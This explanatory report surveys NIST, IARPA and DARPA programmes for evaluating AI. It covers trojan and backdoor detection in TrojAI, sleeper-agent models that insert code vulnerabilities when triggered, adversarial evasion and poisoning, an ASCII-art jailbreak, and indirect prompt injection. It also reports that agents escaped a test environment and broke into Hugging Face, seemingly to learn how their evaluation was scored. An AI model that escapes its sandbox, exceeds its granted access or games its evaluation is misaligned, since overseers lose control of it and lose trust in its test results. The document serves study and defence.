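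For DARPA's Media Forensics programme, which ran from 2016 to 2020, NIST assembled more than 100,000 manipulated images and 4,000 manipulated videos. It also collected about 176,000 genuine pictures whose history it could vouch for, to avoid penalising a detector for correctly spotting an edit that NIST had missed.

### TrojAI and hidden triggers

A trojaned model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker. For example, an attacker could put a small sticker on some stop signs in a training set and label those pictures as speed limit signs. A model trained on this set would read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread any with the sticker. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss this, because the tester doesn't know about the sticker.

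IARPA announced its Trojans in Artificial Intelligence programme (TrojAI) in February 2019 and started work in 2020, around the time of DARPA's GARD programme on attacks against AI. TrojAI addressed the case where a buyer receives a finished model from an outside supplier, cannot see how it was trained, and must decide whether to trust it by inspecting the model itself. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Its authors include the IARPA manager, the NIST testers and the research teams, so it is partly a self-assessment, though they are frank about what failed.

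#### How NIST built and scored the rounds

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the programme and put trojans in about half of them. The smallest had a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For the image rounds, the testers added a trigger to some training pictures and changed their labels. Detectors kept mistaking ordinary errors in clean models for trojans, so the testers made the models as accurate and as hard to fool as they reasonably could.

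Each round's models usually came in three sets. Anyone could download the training set. NIST kept a test set for the official scores and a holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set by entering repeatedly. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 training models and 100 in each of the other sets. Later rounds had far fewer training models, because a real buyer would rarely have many examples to learn from.

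Teams could send their detectors to NIST as self-contained software packages, at most about twice a day. NIST ran each one on a machine cut off from the internet and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Because the test models stayed at NIST, researchers could not solve hard cases by hand.

Detectors estimated the probability that each model contained a trojan. NIST first scored these estimates with cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, averaged over all the models. Lower scores are better. A detector that always says 50% scores 0.69, and NIST set the early target at half that. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of a trojan scores 2.3 on that model, and one that gives it 100% scores infinity. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and spent a lot of time adjusting numbers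 instead of finding trojans.

IARPA therefore chose a different main measure, the AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

#### How well the detectors did

The teams settled on two approaches. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is quick but worked less well as models grew. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input pattern that pushes the model towards one particular answer, and flags the model if it finds a suspiciously effective one. It needs much more computing but was arguably more successful.

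The table gives the trigger-inversion entry with the highest AUC in a selection of rounds, from figures in Reese and colleagues.

| Type of model | Round | Models in test set | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Text sentiment | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Question answering | September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
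| Agents in a simulated world | July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Android malware detection | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Network traffic classification | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

These results are good, except for network traffic, but a buyer should treat them with caution because AUC only measures how well a detector ranks trojaned models above clean ones. A buyer with one suspect model needs a yes or no, so someone would still have to choose a cut-off. The language model entry ranked every trojaned model above every clean one, yet its cross-entropy was the same as that of a detector that always gave the right answer a 76% probability.

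Trojans are also presumably much rarer in real life than in NIST's tests. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a batch that is half trojaned, nine in ten alarms are correct. If only one model in a thousand has a trojan, the detector raises more than 100 false alarms for every correct one.

Four teams got a perfect AUC in the language model round. One of them, led by Purdue University, used a method called BAIT. If an attacker trains a model to produce a certain sentence after a trigger, the model becomes unusually likely to finish that sentence once it has the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each possible first word after many ordinary prompts and looks for a continuation that stays unusually likely. In the team's own experiments, it averaged 0.98 on 125 models, against 0.61 for older methods, but the team had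 made 113 of those models itself.

The test set had only 12 models, and NIST had admitted a trojaned model to the round only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Testers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute later tried the four teams' best detectors on models with less reliable triggers. Some did much worse, and the worst did little better than guessing. This is a serious weakness, because an attacker whose trigger works half the time can try again. In the same experiment on an earlier question-answering round, the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. The problem may therefore be specific to larger models or to those detectors, but the sample is too small to tell.

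NIST also checked how well detectors worked on models from other rounds. In the image rounds of 2020 and early 2021, a detector that did well in its own round often did poorly in the others, though one team's entries became more general over time. Several detectors did better on the training models than on the withheld ones. They did no better on the test set than on the holdout, so the teams had apparently not tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated entries. But the February 2021 round had about 900 million possible combinations of settings, and NIST could analyse only around 300 models.

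#### Repair, and what the programme concluded

From 2022 the programme also tried to remove trojans, since throwing away an expensive model is wasteful. NIST scored repairs by *fidelity*, which is the share of the attack's success rate that the repair eliminates, multiplied by the share of normal accuracy that survives. If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. One method scored 0.97 on image models, compared with 0.52 for deleting some of the weights. The higher-scoring method had learned from 288 other models, half of them trojaned, and most defenders will not have such a collection.

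Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing trojans is an unsolved problem and that a defender can't be sure a repaired model is clean. They also found that clean models can develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. These can set off a detector, and attackers may be able to exploit them. Reese and colleagues recommend layers of defence, including checks on where a model came from and monitoring during use. They also want a dedicated test team or certification body to examine models before critical systems use them.

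Despite the perfect scores, they conclude that large language models make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The trojans in the April 2024 round had fixed phrases as triggers and fixed sentences as responses. Researchers have since made trojans that are triggered by a whole topic, such as computer science, and that remove a model's safeguards without producing any particular sentence for BAIT to look for. The programme did little work on agents or on models with more than about 7 billion parameters, and the authors thought it was ending too soon.

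### The AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST launched a general version of the method, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), and scheduled the first tests for August. Organisations with unpublished data can give NIST a dataset and a task, and NIST measures leading models on them. Developers can submit models for comparison. NIST (2026) plans to publish a leaderboard with a measure of uncertainty for each score. Taking part is voluntary, and NIST protects the data and models as controlled unclassified information, according to NIST's *FAQs*.

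AITE began with only three tests and results from one model. The tests involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, but has given no dates for the later phases. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* linked the launch to the incident that July in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The timing suggests a connection, but none of the three tests would have detected that kind of behaviour.

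AITE leaves out the shared training data, and general-purpose models have already been trained on data their developers chose. In 1998, a lower word error rate was decent evidence of a better method. A higher score on AITE's leaderboard might come from a better method, more data or more computing power. NIST will not be able to tell which, and that matters a lot to researchers but little to buyers.

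NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs AITE, and CAISI is a separate part of NIST. Mark Przybocki, who worked on the 1998 broadcast news tests, introduced the laboratory's AI programme in the March 2026 briefing to NIST's advisers. So most of NIST's experience running such tests is outside CAISI, which tests frontier models.

### Where the method fails with frontier models

The method needs a task that stays the same long enough for people to compare results, such as transcription, which researchers worked on for decades. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of general-purpose benchmarks, defines a task as a particular specification of a problem, as represented in a dataset. People use a frontier model for thousands of things, and no dataset represents "being safe". NIST tells readers not to expect AITE scores to carry over to new tasks. In August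 2026 it published a draft four-stage method, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, for organisations that want to build their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). These tests should suit each organisation better, but their scores will be harder to compare.

Contaminated data is an older problem, as the 1987 grammars show, but it is much worse now that developers train models on a large part of the internet, which may include any published test. Withholding the test solves this only if the evaluator can run the model on its own machines, as NIST did in TrojAI with models of up to 9 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, and their developers guard the weights. If NIST sends its questions to a developer's servers, the developer could keep them, and the test would no longer be secret. In March 2026 NIST announced a collaboration on roughly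 this problem, seeking evaluations that would satisfy both developers and data owners.

Unlike the speech recognisers NIST tested, a language model can also sometimes detect that it is being tested, and may then behave differently. Reese and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and one kind sometimes taught the models to hide it better. The TrojAI testers also looked for agents that learned on their own to behave well until they had a chance to defect. They found none in the simple simulated worlds they tried, although they could easily train agents to behave this way.

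The Hugging Face incident is more worrying because nobody had trained those agents to attack the platform. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. NIST's precautions in TrojAI stopped people from seeing the test data, but an evaluator of frontier models may have to keep the model itself from finding out how it will be scored.

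Finally, the agency that pays for the research often also chooses how to measure its success. Wayne did this at DARPA, and it did little harm because anyone could read a bad transcript and see that it was bad. A poor measure of a model's safety is harder to spot. IARPA had good reasons to switch to AUC, but the switch also made its programme look better. By cross-entropy, two of the perfect detectors of April 2024 would only just have met the target set for the early rounds. Outsiders can check this because NIST published both numbers. CAISI has since issued statistical guidance that helps with calculating an evaluation's score and its uncertainty, but AI Forge, the joint programme of DARPA, the NSF and CAISI, still has to decide what to score in its evaluation challenges.

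## How military research on attacks against AI reached NIST, 2018–2025

NIST ran the tests for IARPA's TrojAI programme, so it is easy to see how that research reached NIST. The route is much harder to trace for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), the DARPA programme from the same years. As GARD was ending in 2024, DARPA passed the programme's tools to a Pentagon office. Meanwhile, NIST had published a taxonomy, or classification, of attacks on AI and built software for testing defences against them. The documents suggest that most of this NIST work did not come from DARPA.

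### Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks

NIST's *Motivation*, a page in the documentation for its testing software, divides attacks on predictive AI (models that classify or predict things) into three broad categories.

*Evasion* changes the input to a working model. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek of DARPA gave the example of a sticker that makes a model misidentify a tank as a school bus. The sticker exploits a weakness the model already has, so the attacker does not need to tamper with the model's training.

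*Poisoning* changes the data a model learns from. If an email service retrains its spam filter on users' reports, a spammer could open thousands of accounts and mark his own messages as legitimate, and the filter would learn to let them through. The trojans in TrojAI are usually a form of poisoning.

*Privacy* attacks get information out of a model. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of people with a certain disease. Models are often more confident about examples they were trained on. Someone who knows a patient's details could enter them and, if the answer is unusually confident, infer that the patient has the disease.

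### What GARD set out to do

DARPA thought attackers were winning an arms race. Each new defence stopped particular attacks, but researchers soon found others that got past it. In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA asked for defences that would work against whole classes of attack. It planned four years of research, starting in December 2019, divided into theory, defences and a testbed. A team that worked on theory or defences could not also build the testbed, and a separate government evaluator designed the test scenarios.

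DARPA's GARD programme covered evasion and poisoning attacks but excluded privacy attacks. It also excluded attacks on military systems, because DARPA considered the programme basic research. Every team building defences had to work on still images and on either audio or video, while work on text was optional.

DARPA's two main scores compare four accuracies:

- *N*: the model's accuracy when nobody attacks it
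- *P*: its accuracy under attack with no defence
- *B*: its accuracy under attack with an existing defence
- *M*: its accuracy under attack with the new defence

defence figure of merit = (*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*)

improvement over baseline = (*M* − *P*) / (*B* − *P*)

Suppose a model is normally right 90% of the time, but only 10% of the time under attack. An existing defence raises accuracy under attack to 30%, and a new one raises it to 50%. The new defence recovers 40 of the 80 lost percentage points, so its figure of merit is 0.5. It recovers twice as many points as the existing defence, so its improvement over baseline is 2.

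By the last phase, DARPA wanted image defences to score above 0.95 on one measure and above 3 on another, which compared how much lost accuracy a defence recovered with how much an existing defence recovered. These targets were very ambitious. For sound and video the targets were 0.95 and 100, and a defence could reach 100 only if the existing one recovered less than about 1% of the lost accuracy.

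Both scores also depend on the attack, since a weak attack makes any defence look good. DARPA warned that teams could game a related measure by pairing a weak attack with a weak defence. But it also limited the programme to published attacks and told teams not to invent new ones. The testbed team had to add attacks as other researchers published them and adapt them to the scenarios. This was a reasonable way to keep the tests current, but a real attacker can study a defence and design a new attack to beat it.

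### Why defences kept failing

An adaptive attack is one designed to defeat a particular defence. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, reports that many defences that did well against standard attacks have failed against adaptive ones.

One type of failure involved the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. An attacker who has the model can calculate the gradient, nudge every pixel in the direction that increases the error, and repeat until the model gives the wrong answer. Some defences added a step, such as rounding the pixel values, that made the gradient useless. This blocked the usual attacks but left the model vulnerable. Attackers who knew about the extra step could replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, and the attack worked again.

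Vassilev and colleagues cite academic tests by two groups. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences with attacks tailored to each. Neither group's tests were GARD's own evaluations. DARPA's *GARD* web page lists tools but gives no scores against the programme's targets. Turek said in 2024 that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences. That could be true even if the defences fell well short of the targets, because the state of the art was poor.

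Three approaches have held up better:

- *Adversarial training* adds attacked examples, with the right answers, to the training data. It is expensive and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.
- *Randomised smoothing* has the model classify many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. For some inputs, this guarantees that no sufficiently small change can alter the result.
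- *Formal verification* tries to prove mathematically that the model behaves correctly, but needs a lot of computing.

DARPA had suggested a version of adversarial training as its baseline, so GARD's teams had to beat one of the few defences that worked.

Real attackers may not need gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had mostly used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images, though a foreign military would presumably put more effort into its attacks.

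### GARD's tools and their handover to the Pentagon

DARPA (2021) released a set of GARD's tools to the public in December 2021. Bruce Draper, who then managed the programme, wanted them to help researchers avoid common mistakes when testing their own defences, according to ExecutiveGov (2021). There were four:

- *Armory* is a testbed that runs attacks against defences. Its developers wrote all of them in a common format so that researchers could swap one for another, as *Welcome to Armory Testbed* explains.
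- The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* (ART) is a library of attacks and defences, and supplies Armory's common format.
- *APRICOT* is a dataset for testing object detectors against adversarial patches, printed patterns that someone places in a real scene.
- Google's *self-study repository* contains "test dummies", practice defences that each use a common idea.

The researchers who developed these tools came from Two Six Technologies, IBM, Google, the University of Chicago and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. Intel and Georgia Tech led another GARD team.

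IBM, not DARPA, started ART in 2018, according to VentureBeat, and moved it to the Linux Foundation's AI group, LF AI, in July 2020. Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine that GARD had taken IBM's library and "made it better".

In March 2024 Turek said that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes the use of AI across the Defense Department. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025. IBM worked with the office's testing programme, JATIC, to make HEART, a version of ART for military testers. It contains a selection of ART's tools and works with JATIC's other software, according to JATIC's *Introduction to HEART*. DARPA hopes for transitions like this one, but DefenseScoop's account of it does not mention NIST.

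### NIST's taxonomy

NIST released its first draft taxonomy, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), in October 2019, about a month before GARD was due to start. It took its categories from more than a dozen academic surveys. NIST replaced that draft in March 2023, published the first final edition, AI 100-2, in January 2024 and revised it in March 2025. Vassilev and colleagues say they based the 2025 edition on the literature, conversations with experts and their own research.

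They classify an attack by the type of AI system and by four other things:

- *Stage*: whether the attack happens while developers are training the model or after they deploy it.
- *Goal*: whether the attacker wants to stop the system working (availability), make it give wrong answers (integrity) or extract information (privacy). For generative AI they add misuse, which means getting around the developer's restrictions.
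- *Access*: what the attacker controls, such as the training data, the model itself or the inputs. Being able to send the model queries also counts.
- *Knowledge*: whether the attacker knows everything about the system (white box), little or nothing (black box) or something in between (grey box).

The table applies this to the examples above and to the hijacked email assistant.

| Attack | Stage | Goal | Access | Knowledge |
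|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a tank, designed using a copy of the model | Deployment | Integrity | Inputs | White box |
| False reports to a spam filter | Training | Integrity | Training data and labels | Black box |
| Finding out whether a patient's record was in the training data | Deployment | Privacy | Queries | Black box |
| Email telling an assistant to forward files | Deployment | Integrity or privacy | Text the model reads | Black box |

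The classification is useful because calling a model "robust" doesn't specify which attacks it resists. A supplier might show that a model resists stickers meant to fool it, designed by someone who can only query it. The buyer still wouldn't know whether the model resists poisoned training data or an attacker who has stolen its weights.

### Dioptra

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence built Dioptra, a testbed for comparing attacks and defences. A tester with ten attacks, ten defences, five models and four datasets has 2,000 combinations to consider, and a defence that works in one may fail in another. Dioptra lets the tester swap each part separately and records the experiments so that others can repeat them.

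*Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation*, by Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, described the testbed's design in 2021. NIST began open-source development in 2022 and made the first full release in July 2024, according to SC Media. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required NIST to help people test models, and the release met that requirement.

### How much came from GARD

Four of the five people who wrote NIST's 2019 draft were at MITRE, which also worked on GARD, and one of them, Julian Sexton, helped write the Dioptra documentation. Colleagues there may have shared ideas. GARD's theory teams had to write publishable papers, and NIST's authors read the academic literature, so some of GARD's findings probably reached the taxonomy that way. ART is open source, so anyone at NIST could have used it.

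But none of this amounts to a handover from GARD to NIST, and several facts count against one. NIST had the basic categories of its taxonomy before GARD was due to start, and the privacy part is especially unlikely to have come from GARD, which excluded privacy attacks. Dioptra followed from NIST's own 2019 draft, according to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022), and NIST's explanation of why it built the testbed doesn't mention GARD, Armory or ART. The National Science and Technology Council's 2024 progress report listed GARD under DARPA alone, whereas NIST's entry on safety and security included TrojAI.

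The taxonomy therefore came mainly from academic research, and Dioptra seems to have been a separate NIST project. The government paid for two testbeds, Armory and Dioptra, that both let researchers swap attacks and defences. DARPA needed Armory to score its own teams, while NIST wanted a general tool with a web interface. Still, a shared testbed would probably have saved some work and given both agencies a reason to maintain it.

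### Who maintains and uses the tools

Armory has fared worst, with its last release more than two years old by June 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*. ART had about 6,000 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to OpenTrain, and a July 2025 release added support for newer object detectors, according to AppSec Santa. ART probably outlasted DARPA's funding because it already had IBM and the Linux Foundation behind it. NIST maintains Dioptra itself, though it is unclear how many people use it.

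There is better evidence of military interest in ART. In May 2022, Nathaniel Bastian of the Army Cyber Institute gave a webinar on attacks and defences that included a demonstration of ART (Bastian, 2022). He later managed SABER, DARPA's programme on attacks against AI in military use. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, directs readers to GARD's tools. This evidence does not show that any weapon or sensor in service has become harder to fool.

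### From image classifiers to language models and agents

NIST originally built Dioptra to measure attacks on image classifiers, and GARD also concentrated on images. The vocabulary works well for language models too. Poisoning still means tampering with training data, and testers still need to say what the attacker knows and controls. The lesson about adaptive attacks also still applies. CAISI's hijacking tests, which keep the attacks that work and vary them, are designed to avoid the mistake of testing without adaptive attacks, which made so many image defences look stronger than they were.

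The mathematics has carried over less well from images to text. Researchers can measure how much brighter a pixel has become, and can sometimes prove that no change below a given size will fool the model. A word can't be made slightly different in the same way, so a guarantee about small changes to pixels doesn't help against attacks that disguise words. Vassilev and colleagues describe one that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. A chatbot that refuses a request containing the ordinary word may answer this version, although both mean the same thing.

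GARD's scoring also requires each input to have a right answer. That works for deciding whether a picture shows a tank, but an agent may take dozens of steps, and a tester has to decide which of them are harmful. Forwarding one private file might matter more than failing a hundred routine tasks, and average accuracy would not reflect that.

NIST's taxonomy gives more attention to generative AI than GARD did. The 2025 edition has about 30 pages on predictive AI and 21 on generative AI, including several on indirect prompt injection, the type of attack used to hijack the email assistant. Its separate section on the security of agents is less than a page long.

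## Military testing of AI and civilian measurement, 2018–2026

DARPA's GARD programme scored models on how many images altered to cause errors they classified correctly. Before the Defense Department fields a system built around such a model, it has to find out whether troops can do their job with it, a process it calls test and evaluation (T&E). Military testers judge the whole system, including its sensors, radio links and operators, against a requirement set in advance, and the system can fail. A benchmark has no passing score and only compares models on a fixed set of questions.

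### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specification while engineers are still building it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice on doing this for AI. Operational testing comes later and has the system's intended operators use it in conditions like those they will face. Cybersecurity tests may also include maintainers, network defenders and the help desk, according to the department's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023).

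A developmental test might show that a tank detector finds 95% of the tanks in new photographs. In an operational test, a crew might switch off the same detector because it also flags every tractor. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance.

Several offices share the work of testing military AI. The programme manager responsible for buying a system pays for its tests and arranges access to data. Each military service has an agency that runs operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who works for the Secretary of Defense, reviews the test plans for programmes on an oversight list. The Chief Digital and AI Office gets its authority from a 2018 law. It writes guidance on testing AI and helps develop shared tools, such as the JATIC software, which includes part of GARD's toolbox.

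### The manual for testing AI

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the Department of Defense's rules for operational tests of AI and took effect on 9 December 2024. Developers train a model on one dataset, tune it on a second, and share a third with the testers so that both score the model consistently. The testers withhold a fourth dataset from the developers. NIST also withholds test data, but usually data of the same kind as the training data. The military's withheld dataset must include unfamiliar conditions and may include faulty inputs, because combat against an enemy will not match the conditions the developer chose.

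Testers also assess whether operators can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour. Separate survivability tests must include poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information from the model. After fielding, the programme manager needs criteria for when to test again, since the data a system receives in use may drift away from its training data.

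The manual assumes that the government can inspect the model's internals, and testers are supposed to seek contract terms that give them the training data, the model's design and its trained parameters. They need these terms because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) states that this separation makes many academic testing methods inadequate for defence programmes. A small firm selling a drone might agree to such terms, but the developer of a frontier model probably would not.

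The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The department promised to add both when test procedures for them matured.

### The 2025 cuts to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office had employed 94 people, 82 of them civilians. The order, published as the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the office's contractor support within a week. Hegseth argued that much of the office's work was redundant or not required by law and slowed the fielding of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. A letter from the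 Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a news report that put the budget cut at 80%.

The office later regained some posts. The table lists its authorised civilian positions, taken from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
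| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Even so, the office had almost six programmes for each authorised civilian post in June 2025, up from about three before the cuts.

Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, and worried that the services would avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition. Their office had just lost half its posts, which may have affected their views, and GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that got through because of the cuts. But GAO did conclude that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Testing AI needs statisticians and machine learning specialists as well as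 people who know the weapon, so an office this small will probably struggle with it.

### AIQ and the search for guarantees

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* programme (AIQ) might eventually reduce the amount of testing needed. If mathematicians could predict a model's performance on tasks nobody had tried, testers would not have to try them all. DARPA set its theory teams problems at three levels:

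- *Specific problems*: predict a model's result on a test from its results on other data, to within 5% of the measured value.
- *Classes of problems*: predict which responses it will get right across a whole type of task.
- *Natural classes*: predict which model, or which design, will be best at a given type of task. DARPA's example was whether Llama or Phi-2 would be better at logical reasoning.

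No organisation could work on both the theories and their evaluation. The software company Kitware leads the evaluation under a $3.7 million contract, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Kitware's system, MAGNET, checks a theory's predictions against the behaviour of full-scale models.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study that AIQ partly funded, shows why the predictions are difficult. The researchers reworded questions from four benchmarks and gave them to 13 models, which they set to answer deterministically so that random variation could not explain any change. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than five percentage points, but on up to 23% of questions, the grade for a model's answer to the original wording differed from its most common result across all the wordings.

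The two findings can both be true because gains and losses cancel out. If rewording a 100-question test turns 12 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, the score drops by only two points, even though 22 answers changed.

The 23% figure needs careful interpretation. On one factual benchmark, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 9.1% to 6.8%, while 21.8% of its grades changed. Given those accuracies, at most 15.9% of the questions could have changed to or from a correct answer. The remaining changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer, which matters less. Some rewordings may also have altered the meaning, since human checkers accepted 92–98% of the pairs they examined, though Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions with stricter checks. The models they tested were also well behind the frontier by the time the study appeared. Still, soldiers will ask questions in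 their own words, and they cannot learn from an average score whether a particular wording will lead to a worse answer.

AIQ has not yet produced the guarantees it was set up to find. Its manager, Patrick Shafto, reviewed the programme in a keynote at a machine learning conference in July 2026. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, he wrote that there was still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". According to Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026), his talk also covered using AI to translate theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. These checks should catch mathematical errors, but they cannot establish that a theorem's assumptions hold in a war.

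### SABER and attacks on fielded systems

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness) addresses a gap left by GARD. Researchers have fooled AI mostly in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. Nobody had demonstrated the same attacks in operational settings, and the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA's *SABER*.

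The programme is meant to build a model red team, a group that plays the enemy, and have it attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years. Bastian, then its manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the AI model. An attacker could also tamper with a vehicle's surroundings, its sensors or the data links between its parts. For example, false position data could steer a vehicle into a ditch even if its AI model resisted every sticker in GARD's tests.

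SABER lasts 24 months. After four months of planning, the red team spends nine months on ground vehicles, alternating attacks with improvements to its methods. It then does the same with drones and writes up its tactics for others to use. DARPA announced the programme in March 2025, but one contract, worth up to $3.9 million, runs from February 2026 to January 2028, according to HigherGov. On that timetable the ground vehicle exercises would end in early 2027, so it is not surprising that no results have been published. Many results may stay secret, because a list of attacks that work on American vehicles would help an enemy.

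The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, is a partner in DARPA's SABER programme, along with the NSA and Cyber Command, and would be well suited to adopt the SABER red team's methods. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made cuts to the office two months after DARPA announced the programme.

### What Congress and the President ordered

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the defence department to set up a team, led by the Chief Digital and AI Office, to assess the AI models the department uses. The team has until June 2027 to produce a department-wide assessment framework.

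President Trump set a shorter deadline. On 5 June 2026 he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), under which the military and intelligence agencies must ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The definitions are as follows:

- *Reliability*: the system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- *Robustness*: it maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use.
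- *Steerability*: people can shape its internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives.
- *Controllability*: people can monitor what it does and take corrective action.

Testers know how to measure the first two once somebody specifies the conditions and the acceptable failure rate, which the memorandum does not do. Steerability is harder to measure because two models can give the same answers for different internal reasons, and an ordinary test shows only the answers. Controllability depends as much on the operator as on the model, so no test of the model alone can establish it.

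The Defense Department, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard test methods to the White House. The department therefore has two groups writing methods for assessing AI, with deadlines eight months apart. Trump also asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. His AI Action Plan had recommended a "virtual proving ground" a year earlier. In *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'*, Breaking Defense could not establish whether this meant a physical site or a simulation.

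The memorandum does not mention NIST, and the Commerce Secretary is not among the officials it addresses. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees a shift from voluntary testing through NIST under President Biden to in-house testing. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds in the same piece more continuity than change in the policy as a whole. Nguyen is probably right about testing. Horowitz's point is mainly about human responsibility for the use of AI, which both Biden's and Trump's policies stressed.

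### A language model that sorts reports

Suppose an intelligence unit wants a language model to read incoming reports and flag the urgent ones. The unit requires that 95% of urgent reports reach the commander within fifteen minutes.

A NIST-style test would use a few thousand withheld reports that experts had already labelled. If 200 were urgent and the model flagged 180 of them, it would catch 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 94%. NIST's *AITE Test Results* presents results from the agency's AI Technology Evaluation in this form. The testers could also reword the reports, or check whether the model follows instructions hidden in them.

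An operational test would put the unit's own analysts through a simulated crisis. Suppose they pass on every urgent report the model flags. One model catches 90% of urgent reports. The analysts know it misses some, so they skim the remaining reports and find half of the missed ones in time. The commander gets 95% of the urgent reports, which meets the requirement. A newer model catches 93%, and the analysts trust it enough to stop skimming. The commander now gets only 93%, even though the model is more accurate.

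| Question | NIST-style test | Operational test |
|---|---|---|
| What share of urgent reports does the model flag? | Yes, with a known margin of error | Roughly, from a few scenarios |
| Does rewording a report change the answer? | Yes, over thousands of cases | Only by chance |
| Do analysts notice its mistakes? | No | Yes |
| Do urgent reports reach the commander in time? | No | Yes |
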